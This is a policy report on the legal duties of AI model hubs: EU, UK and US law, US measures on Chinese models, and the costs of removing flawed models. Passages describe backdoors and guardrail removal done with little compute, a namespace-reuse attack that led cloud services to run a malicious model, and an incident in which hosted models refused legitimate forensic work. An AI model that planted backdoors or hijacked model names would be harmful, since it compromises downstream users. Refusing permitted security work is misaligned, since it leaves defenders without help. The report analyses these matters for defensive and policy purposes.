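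According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a company uploads a model it developed to another company's hub, the developer is the provider, not the hub. The first upload to a public hub that serves the EU counts as placing the model on the market. So if a small laboratory uploads its chat model to Hugging Face, the laboratory acquires legal duties but Hugging Face doesn't. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

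Whether the laboratory's model counts as general-purpose depends mainly on the computation used to train it. The Commission's indicative threshold is 10²³ operations, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. With seven billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

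6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³

The model is therefore over the threshold, but well below the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Providers of models above that level must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The laboratory is exempt from some of the remaining duties if its licence and documentation meet the conditions for open-source release. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it doesn't have to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on the model. That documentation could have been a natural place to warn them of a flaw. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

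Most makers of derivatives have no duties as providers either. The European Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the laboratory's model, that threshold is about 2.1 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens takes roughly 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold.

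This compute threshold suits ordinary hobbyists but works badly for safety, because someone can remove a model's guardrails or insert a backdoor with very little computation. Such a change might be significant in the ordinary sense, and the Commission could say so in a particular case, but under the threshold it would not normally count. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and may revise its approach.

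### When the Commission wants a model withdrawn

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can also ask for measures to reduce that risk. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider before the Commission makes a request. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Ignoring a request is one of the grounds for a fine.

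The power is more effective for hosted models, which a company can switch off. Only the hub could remove all the copies of an open-weight model on its site, and Article 93 doesn't empower the Commission to make requests to hubs. The Commission would have to seek the hub's voluntary cooperation, or someone would have to report the copies under the DSA.

The Act's duties for "distributors" wouldn't fill the gap. A distributor is someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI *system* available on the EU market, and a file of weights is a model, not a system. Most of a distributor's duties also concern high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or to assess students. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for those uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

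A hub might become a distributor of some browser apps once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. If a school could use a Hugging Face Space to mark exams, the app could be a high-risk system, and Hugging Face would be supplying it to the school. A distributor that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must stop supplying it until someone corrects it. Hugging Face could argue that it only hosts the app and that the developer supplies it, and the Act's definition of a distributor doesn't settle the point.

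Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, authorities can require the removal of website content about a product, including an AI system, or an explicit warning to visitors, if they have no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. A regulator could therefore order a warning on a dangerous app's page, which is close to the duty to flag discussed earlier. But a regulator has to choose to use this power. It also covers systems, so a page that offers only weights would probably fall outside it.

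### The ban on undressing apps

The July amendments also contain something close to a duty to fix a known flaw. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Being technically able to generate this material doesn't by itself put a system in breach, but offering such a system is illegal in two cases.

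The law applies in two cases. In the first, the system is intended to produce such material. The second covers ordinary image generators and editors. It applies if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that people can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported. A developer that installs a filter but ignores reports that people are getting round it could therefore break the law.

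AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face Spaces suggests that many apps would struggle to pass this test. Terms of use that forbid undressing people are unlikely to be enough. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, list usage restrictions among many possible safeguards. The Irish law firm William Fry infers from this in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a provider relying on contract terms alone would find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate.

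The AI Act doesn't normally apply to AI systems released under open-source licences, but it does apply to those that fall under its list of banned practices, according to the text of Article 2(12) in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The authorities must take the method of release into account. When people get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how it was distributed, and the European Union gives open-source release as an example. It expects more from providers who keep control of a system through a website and could monitor it for misuse.

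That distinction is sensible because only a provider that keeps control of a system can correct it for every user. The ban covers systems, so it is harder to apply to model weights alone. Many of the celebrity models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face might therefore fall outside it until someone built them into an app.

The provider is normally the person who offers the app, not the hub. A hobbyist might argue that a free app isn't placed on the market, because the definition requires a commercial activity. But an app that breaks the ban is illegal content under the DSA, and a report with a test result could give the hub the knowledge that puts its protection from liability at risk. Together, the two laws come close to requiring hubs to suspend such apps.

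Testing whether a model can generate child abuse material is legally risky because the test itself may produce it. The regulation allows for this where national law provides a defence, and mentions evaluations of whether a system complies with the ban. A hub would have to check the law in each country where its testers work.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000. Purely private use of such apps is mostly a matter for national criminal law, according to William Fry.

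On the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps, The Brussels Times reports. It asked whether they had assessed the risks and how they stopped people, including children, from downloading illegal apps. The questions were sent under DSA rules for very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face, with about 18 million users worldwide, wasn't on the list, although the DSA also counts visitors without an account. The size threshold is a poor guide to a hub's importance, because app makers can get their models from a hub with far fewer users than an app store.

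The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027. They would be a good place to specify what a hub should do about a model that dozens of undressing apps use.

### Security updates and product safety

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's most direct law on patches. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to fix security flaws without delay and to provide free updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must supply security fixes separately from new features. That would help companies that want a fix without other changes to the model.

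Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

It is doubtful whether the Act covers bare weights, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. The program around a model and the chat template in a GGUF file are easier to classify as software. Because the Act is about cybersecurity, an email agent that can be hijacked could have a vulnerability in the legal sense, but a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb probably wouldn't. Open-source software that its developers don't supply commercially is largely exempt.

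A hub that only hosts products falls outside the Act, because recital 20 says that hosting them on open repositories doesn't in itself make them available on the market. A hub's provider counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. Hugging Face's free public pages don't seem to meet that condition. The Dell Enterprise Hub, which offers a selected catalogue to corporate customers, looks more like commercial supply.

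The difference could be large, because a distributor that learns of a vulnerability must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. If the distributor has reason to believe a product breaks the Act's rules, it must stop supplying the product and make sure it is corrected, withdrawn or recalled. That is nearly the duty this report is about, and EU law already imposes it on shops that sell routers. But the legislators deliberately spared open repositories because volunteers and small projects depend on them.

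Companies that build on open models will do some of the checking and fixing instead. The maker of a commercial homework app, for example, will have to check the outside components it uses, including open-source ones. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must fix the problem in its own product and tell whoever maintains the component. Developers on hubs should therefore hear about more flaws, if they have left a working contact address.

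EU product-safety law has stricter rules for online marketplaces. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a marketplace must act on an official order about a dangerous product within two working days and deal with other reports within three. After a recall, it must directly contact the affected buyers it can identify. But the regulation defines a marketplace as a site where consumers can conclude contracts with traders to buy products. People download most models for free, often from hobbyists, so a hub isn't a marketplace in this sense, whether or not a model file counts as a product. A hub that let businesses sell models to consumers could count as one.

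A new directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation when a manufacturer failed to supply a safety update that was within its control. It too exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that puts a free model into a paid product takes on the liability, so it has good reason to check the model for flaws.

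### Britain: duties about content and a crime about tools

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let users encounter content uploaded by other users. Its definition of content includes "data of any description", so the Act almost certainly covers a model hub with British users. The hub must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a hub up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

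Britain's Online Safety Act is less useful against a model than against the sample images on its page. Content is illegal under the Act if using, possessing or publishing certain "words, images, speech or sounds" amounts to an offence. Sample images clearly fit that wording, but a file of weights doesn't in any ordinary sense. The Act also leaves out offences concerning the safety or quality of goods. A British user who reports an abusive sample image can expect the hub to remove it, but the model that made the image may stay.

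As drafted, the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition of an image generator includes information in electronic form, which describes a file of weights much better than "words, images, speech or sounds" does.

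Whether a model falls within the offence depends on the words "made or adapted". A derivative fine-tuned on abuse images would clearly be covered. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably wouldn't be, because Runway built it as a general image generator, even though its training data included some abuse images. Derivatives trained on adult pornography are harder to classify, because a prosecutor would have to show what the maker had adapted them for. The offence is aimed at people with a criminal purpose and does little about careless developers or unpatched flaws.

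In Britain, as in the EU, testing whether a model can produce abuse images can be an offence. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations run such tests legally. Hubs could use the results to decide which models to remove.

### America's protection for hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects a site that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. A hub may therefore delist a model or leave it up with little risk of a civil lawsuit.

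A platform's knowledge of harmful content affects its liability much less in the United States than in Europe. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake adverts for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. He told AOL, but the posts kept appearing. A federal appeals court held that AOL wasn't liable, even after his notice. The judges feared that liability after notice would lead sites to delete whatever anyone complained about. On that reasoning, a hub that ignored a detailed report of a backdoor in a user's model would have a strong defence.

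Section 230 might allow a duty to warn users even where it would bar a duty to remove content. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California allowed a woman to sue Internet Brands, the owner of a networking site for models. She alleged that the company knew two men were using the site to find victims to rape, and had failed to warn users. The court held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim, because the company could have given a warning without removing or changing anything users had posted.

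That reasoning fits a warning banner on a flawed model's page. But Internet Brands allegedly learned of the danger from an outside source, and the danger came from what two men did offline. With a flawed model, the danger is in the uploaded file itself, so a court might decide that the claim treats the hub as the file's publisher. The ruling also left open whether the company owed the woman a duty. American courts haven't decided a case like this about model weights.

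The protection doesn't cover federal criminal law, so prosecutors could pursue a hub that knowingly distributed child sexual abuse material. It also covers only information provided by someone else, so a hub that helps to create harmful content can lose it. This makes apps that run on the hub's own computers riskier for the hub than downloads. Who "provides" an image is unsettled when a visitor writes the prompt, someone else wrote the app and the hub's computer generates the image.

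Congress has made one recent exception to this hands-off approach. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to images, so a victim could have a sample picture removed from a model's page while the model itself remains available.

A state would have trouble going further alone because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. Congress could require hubs to act on known flaws, though uploaders might argue that publishing weights is free speech. Federal appeals judges have accepted that argument for source code, but people don't read weights, so the outcome is hard to predict.

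### The plan to make hosts answer for Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered a much harsher rule for Chinese models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which cites the news site Axios, the White House discussed an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed that the models were secure and accepted legal responsibility for any security problems. The report appeared in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, but officials had been exploring such measures since 2025. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models that summer and then dropped them.

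A hub couldn't honestly give such a guarantee, because it can't rule out hidden backdoors. It would be liable for flaws nobody had found. A sensible company would remove all Chinese models, whatever their quality, and would then have to decide what to do with thousands of derivatives others had made from them.

Some supporters of pressure on Chinese models didn't want to go that far. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to deter banks and other regulated companies. He warned against frightening the big cloud companies, because start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Similarly, if Hugging Face removed a Chinese model, people could get it from a hub that doesn't scan models or respond to reports. Ball isn't a neutral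 observer, because OpenAI sells models that compete with the Chinese ones.

President Trump had signed an earlier executive order, on advanced AI and security, on 2 June. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, nothing in it may be read as authorising compulsory licences or advance approval for developing or distributing models. That limits how officials can use the order but wouldn't stop the president from signing a different one.

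Officials could also use a trade blacklist, the Entity List. Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Hindustan Times reports that a listing would probably require American companies to get a licence to access a laboratory's technology. It is questionable whether that requirement would cover models on a hub, because the list mainly restricts exports to listed firms. Downloading weights that are already public would probably stay legal, but a commercial hosting deal with the developer would be riskier.

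By August the administration had backed away from the toughest options. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on the New York Times, senior officials had debated sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for them. The administration decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

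Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as mostly about money and market power, with security added on. His description seems fair to both sides. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the defence of open models, which run on Nvidia's chips. Within weeks, the company had agreed to buy the biggest hub for these models.

The White House also left open-weight models out of a new programme under which companies voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing. Officials told American AI companies about the exclusion on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. For hubs, testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards and the results could have warned hubs of flaws before the first download.

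Later that month, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering Kimi K3 on their clouds, and it wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, too many for most companies to run themselves, so a liability rule would have affected cloud services more than hubs. Cloud companies can at least switch a model off or filter its answers. Hubs matter more for smaller Chinese models that fit on a laptop.

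Since then, the main American action has concerned computing power. On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round export controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so.

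The rule doesn't require hubs to remove, flag or test models, but it could affect how quickly developers replace flawed ones. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said its major releases, now roughly six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Small fixes need much less computing power than a new flagship model. But a flaw that developers can fix only by training a new model might stay on hubs for twice as long, and American law doesn't require the hubs to mention it.

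## What removal costs people who build on open models

A hub that removes a flawed model also takes it away from people who use it lawfully. The laws described so far barely address these users. Researchers have measured some of the harms of removal, but others are supported only by a single case or by argument.

| Cost | State of the evidence | Main way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Software breaks | Partly measured | Notice, and an error message that gives the reason |
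| Attackers take over abandoned names | Demonstrated in tests | Reserve the names |
| Nobody can repeat a study | Measured for hosted models, mostly argued for open ones | Keep the files for researchers |
| Defenders lose a tool | One well-documented case | Prepare private copies in advance |
| Hubs remove harmless models | Individual cases, no overall rate | Reversible blocks and quick appeals |
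| Users move to worse hosts | Movement documented, extra harm not measured | Share removal notices between hubs |
| Small hubs can't afford to comply | Argued | Lighter rules on staffing and paperwork |

### Software that stops working

After a platform removes a model, any program that tries to download it by name gets an error. A server that has already saved the files can keep running for months, so its owner may not discover the problem until they add a second server that needs to download the model.

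The best-known precedent comes from ordinary software. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu was in a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of one of his packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. When npm gave the name to Kik, he deleted all 273 of his packages without warning. One of them was left-pad, an 11-line function that pads text on the left. Deleting it broke thousands of other packages, including the widely used Babel and React Native, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016).

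npm reported seeing hundreds of failures a minute. Within ten minutes another programmer had published an identical package, but as version 1.0.0, and some popular projects specifically required version 0.0.3. npm didn't normally let anyone republish a deleted version, so its staff restored 0.0.3 from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours. According to BTW Media, nobody has established how many installations failed.

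Afterwards npm let developers delete a package themselves only in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask staff, who checked whether other packages depended on it. The window is now generally 72 hours. Within days of the change, some users had created packages that depended on everything in the registry, which gave every package at least one dependent. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) recounts that these users cooperated when npm decided to remove the packages. A model hub shouldn't promise to keep every model that others depend on, because an attacker could then protect a malicious model by uploading a derivative of it.

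npm could simply restore left-pad because nothing was wrong with the package. A hub that removes a model for a serious flaw can't do the same, and it will probably remove identical copies too. Users then need a different model, which may be hard to find. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Models Become Dependencies* that models rarely have clear equivalents, since even two from the same family can behave differently in practice.

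Removal can also break software that doesn't need the removed weights. When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, some people couldn't load derivative models in the usual way, even with the complete model in a single file on their own machine, because Hugging Face's Diffusers toolkit looked up the model's settings in Runway's repository. A user called dn6 explained the next day that loading still worked for anyone with a saved copy of that repository. Everyone else had to point their code to another copy.

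Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models on Hugging Face that others had been built from, and found that 1,612 of them (4.8%) had been deleted. Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had 3,038 broken references. A broken reference is a gap in the record of which model was built from which, and doesn't prove that any software failed. A fully fine-tuned model contains all its own weights and runs without its parent. But an adapter, a small file that stores only the changes to a model, is useless without the original, and adapters are common among image generators.

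Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects and found 328 changes of model for which the developers had recorded a reason. Only 12 of these, or 3.7%, involved the retirement of a model or of a feature that used it, and some of those retirements were the developers' own choice. Another three changes followed new limits on access or use. The true share could be higher, because developers gave reasons for only 23% of all changes and for an even smaller share of removals. The sample also didn't include private companies' software.

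These numbers come from a period when hubs removed few popular models. A strict duty could lead them to remove more. For example, if Hugging Face delisted every model that Protect AI had listed as unsafe, that could affect up to 5,040 GitHub projects, by Nguyen, Le and Babar's count.

Many models fail for reasons other than removal. *Bolo* (2026) tried to run models with above-average download counts, using code copied from Hugging Face's documentation, and many didn't work, often because a supporting piece of software was missing. Engineers who build on open models already spend time on such repairs, and removal adds to that work.

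People who favour removal can reply that stopping serious harm justifies a few hours of repair. In an article in the AI Incident Database, people who had pressed companies over AI-generated abuse images called the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "major triumph". It is hard to argue that 3,038 broken references outweigh the concern about such images. But the hub can usually protect the public without leaving engineers to guess what went wrong.

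A "page not found" error could mean that the owner deleted the model or made it private, that the name was mistyped, or that the hub has a fault. In the Hugging Face thread *Message "Sorry, we can't find the page you are looking for."*, users whose code had worked the day before got this error for Stable Diffusion 1.5, long before Runway withdrew it. The cause was a bug affecting some popular accounts. Cloud services can return more specific errors. When Sarkar (2026) requested retired models from a commercial service for *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the service returned the code for permanent removal, with the date and a reference number.

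The tombstone page suggested earlier, a notice at a removed model's address, could provide the same details in machine-readable form.

Advance notice helps too, but it gives people time to save copies, as it did at Civitai. A hub could prevent some of this copying by hiding the model's page and refusing requests for the latest version, while continuing for another 30 days to serve programs that name an exact commit, whose identifier most newcomers wouldn't know. In the final week, the hub could also switch the files off for an hour at a time, so that engineers discover which of their systems depend on the model while they can still change them. None of this should apply to malware, because every extra download may infect another machine.

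### Names that attackers can take over

An error is at least visible. A removed model's name can also start working again, with someone else's files behind it.

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account name and the model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. An attacker who did so could upload a malicious model under the old model's full name, and programs that still used that name would then download the attacker's files.

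If the original owner deletes the account, the programs fail until an attacker takes over the name, which may alert someone. A transfer is more dangerous because the programs keep working. Suppose a larger company buys our small laboratory, moves the chat model to its own account and closes the laboratory's. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change any code. But if an attacker registers the laboratory's old account name and uploads a model there, requests go to the attacker's model instead. The homework helper keeps running throughout, so its makers have no reason to check which model it uses.

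Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Saraf and Balassiano registered one abandoned name for each service, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the machine running the model. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, and on Microsoft's the access came with the deployment's permissions. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

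The experiment shows that the attack works, but Saraf and Balassiano don't report any real victims. Their cases began with owners who closed their accounts. If a hub removes one model and leaves the account open, no outsider can register the account's name. A duty to remove models would create this danger if it led hubs to delete whole accounts, or angry developers to delete their own, as Koçulu did with his packages.

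The easiest cost of removal to avoid is the risk that someone else takes over a removed model's name. After left-pad, npm promised that if a developer completely deleted a package that others depended on, a placeholder would hold its name, though people could still ask npm's staff for it. A model hub could do the same with tombstone pages and never release the name of an account whose models other people have used. A few newcomers would then have to choose a different name.

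Cloud companies and users can also protect themselves. After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared, and it now blocks deployment of those models. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to pin an exact version or keep their own copy. Pinning works because the attacker's repository wouldn't contain the old commit's identifier, so the program would get an error. But as described earlier, a pinned program also misses the developer's corrections.

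### Research that nobody can repeat

Scientists who test a model need others to be able to run the same version. The best measurements of what happens when a version disappears come from hosted models, which companies often retire.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most commonly used language models. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of them, the provider retired the model before the paper came out or within two years afterwards, or planned to retire it by then. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

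All of these retirements concerned commercial models, which accounted for 6,936 of the mentions, so the share among commercial models alone is about 54%. Open-weight models had another 1,089 mentions. Wolfrath and colleagues assigned them no retirement date, because anyone can keep the weights, and recommended them for work that others will need to repeat. That assumption is reasonable today, but it depends on someone continuing to supply the files. They advise researchers to archive the weights alongside the paper.

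The study counts retirements, not failed attempts to repeat the research. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) made such attempts in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, which examined 69 studies that used commercial models. Only five were fit to be repeated, and the team couldn't fully reproduce any of them. At least four studies relied on models that were no longer available, a problem the team couldn't solve. Others had incomplete code, missing instructions or unspecified software versions, so most of this research would be impossible to check even if every model stayed online.

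Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar tested how consistently several open models described the structure of a prompt, running them on a commercial hosting service. When he checked again on 17 August, the service had dropped ten of the 15 models he had named, including four of the eight in his main results.

An earlier version of Sarkar's study had also concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were inaccessible. He later suspected that his own software had caused this result, because it stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds. He withdrew the conclusion but couldn't confirm the cause, because the models had been retired. He could recheck much of the rest only because he had saved 293 of the models' raw answers.

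A reviewer could still download and run the retired models that have public weights, such as Google's Gemma 3, so Sarkar goes too far in writing that nobody can re-examine the retired models. The reviewer couldn't be certain that the service had used the same weights, but the test would be much better than none. Hubs therefore act as a backup for research done on hosted services, and a hub that deletes a model may remove the last practical way to check a result.

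Deletion also hinders safety work on the model itself. Anyone confirming a reported backdoor, or testing whether a patch removes it, needs the original file. So does a hub trying to find derivatives by comparing weights. A hub should therefore normally keep a private copy of anything it delists. A court order or a law against possessing the file could prevent this, as may happen in some countries with models trained on abuse images.

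Those who favour removal often propose researcher-only access. As with GPT-4chan, restricting access cannot guarantee that a model stays with researchers once one of them has downloaded it. Getting approval also takes researchers time. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) left out 1,497 models because each required the owner's permission, and asking so many owners was impractical. In one of the software projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied, a developer replaced a model partly to avoid this kind of requirement.

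A hub could make access easier by approving a researcher once for its whole archive of removed models, with a deadline for the decision. It could keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let researchers test them remotely. Researchers would then be able to repeat most published experiments or check a backdoor's trigger, but not study what happens when someone trains the model further.

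After removing a model, a platform could at no risk keep a public tombstone page with the model's documentation, its test results and the hash of each file. The hashes would let a scientist prove years later that an archived copy is the one used in a paper, but the paper would have to name the exact commit. Only 6.64% of the models in the versioning study had any explicit version information, and developers often replaced weights without changing the stated version.

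### A tool that defenders needed

In the best-documented case, from July 2026, hosted models blocked much of Hugging Face's investigation into the break-in by OpenAI's agents. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the investigators had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused "a large part of that work".

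The investigators then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI analysis with doing in hours what would usually take days. The investigators could reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

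A duty to remove models with weak resistance to misuse could cover tools like GLM-5.2, since CAISI's mixed results could lead a hub to treat it as seriously flawed. Yet a model that refused anything resembling an attack might have been useless to the investigators. A government ban could also have made such tools unavailable. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) mentioned the episode alongside reports that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

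This is a single case, reported by Hugging Face, a company that makes its money from open models. Nobody has shown that every hosted model would have refused, or measured how often defenders face this problem. Hugging Face also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face's practical advice also weakens the case against removal. It tells defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. A company that follows this advice already has the files, so a later removal won't affect it. Providers of hosted models could help by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, which would protect defenders without making the same model available to everyone.

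Large companies are more likely to be ready, though. A small firm that starts looking for a suitable model after a break-in needs one immediately, and it may have neither the hardware to run it nor an existing agreement with a provider. If a hub restricts a model that security teams use, it should offer them a way to get approval within hours.

### Mistaken removals and small developers

Everyone who moderates at scale makes mistakes. For a model hub, they can come from a scanner's false alarm, a wrong similarity match or a malicious report.

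Cases such as CIRCL's disputed warning and GitHub's removal of youtube-dl show how this can happen, but not how often. A hub could estimate the rate by publishing how many models it removed, how many owners appealed and how many models it restored. The share restored would be a minimum, since some owners never appeal.

Small developers are the most likely to give up. A large company has lawyers and staff who read its email every day. A student who uploaded a model two years ago may not see the notice until long after the deadline, and may have lost the training data that would help answer it. Meanwhile, people who built on the model switch to something else and have little reason to come back.

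A hub can take some of this burden off the developer by asking more of the person who reports the flaw. The report should name the exact version and include a test that staff can repeat. If the test doesn't show the flaw, the developer shouldn't have to prove anything. Companies that depend on the model should also be able to appeal, since they may have more to lose than a hobbyist developer who no longer works on it.

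The hub should also make its first block easy to reverse. When it restores a model, it should bring back the same address, files and commit identifiers, so that pinned programs work again without anyone editing them. The left-pad repair showed that identical files under a new version number aren't enough. Exact restoration is possible only if staff blocked the files instead of deleting them.

People who favour removal can fairly answer that waiting for certainty also harms people, and that a mistaken two-day block will do most developers little lasting damage. But a mistaken six-month block may end a project, so a deadline for the hub's answer matters more than a long argument before the block.

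### Where users go next

Some users move to another host after a removal. Earlier cases show that uploaders do the same, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* concludes that models people have compressed and copied across accounts and registries remain available whatever happens to the original. Nobody has measured whether users suffer more harm on the new hosts, but a site with no scanner or reporting form is less likely to give them a warning or a corrected version.

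This is a good argument for warning users about a moderate flaw instead of removing the model. It is much weaker for malware or a model made to produce abuse images, because a well-run hub could keep those users only by continuing to supply them. Many people also won't follow a removed model elsewhere. Most of the copies described earlier had few downloads, although the leading copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had many.

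Hubs could reduce the problem by sending one another a notice on the day they remove a model, with the file hashes, the reason and the evidence. The receiving hub should check the evidence before it acts, or one hub's mistake would spread to the others. Researchers could then compare downloads across several hubs before and after a removal to see how much of the demand moved to other hubs and how much disappeared.

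A strict duty could also leave users with fewer hubs to choose from, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a hub's size. Keeping one person available at all hours means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $100,000 a year, the total is $500,000 a year. That is about 17 cents per model for Hugging Face, which has 3 million models, and $50 per model for a hub with 10,000. A site run by volunteers couldn't pay it.

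The figures are illustrative and exaggerate the gap, because a large hub gets more reports and needs more reviewers. No one seems to have measured what such a duty would cost hubs of different sizes. Still, small hubs would likely bear a heavier burden for their size, which is a concern when one company already dominates the field and Nvidia is about to buy it.

Lawmakers can exempt small hubs from round-the-clock staffing and annual reports, as the EU's Digital Services Act exempts the smallest platforms from most of its extra duties. Small hubs should still have to remove confirmed malware after a clear report, since an attacker driven off Hugging Face would look for a hub without that duty. Removal needn't take much time or money, because a volunteer can block a file in a few minutes and scanners such as ClamAV are free. Weighing a disputed report about a model's behaviour takes far more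 work, and a small hub may need to rely on someone else's tests.

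## Who should decide, and by what rule

Removing a flawed model can protect some people and take a useful tool away from others, so someone has to decide which matters more. People who have taken a public position disagree about whether hubs should decide and whether the law should force them to act.

### A legal duty to remove

Much of the support for a duty on hubs comes from people who work to combat sexual abuse. Australia's eSafety already enforces one version of this duty, and the charity Thorn wants platforms to withdraw the models most used to make abuse images. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that hubs foreseeably amplify harm if they don't look for and remove models designed to make intimate images without consent. Their argument is about responsibility and doesn't propose a law, but courts also consider whether harm was foreseeable in negligence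 cases.

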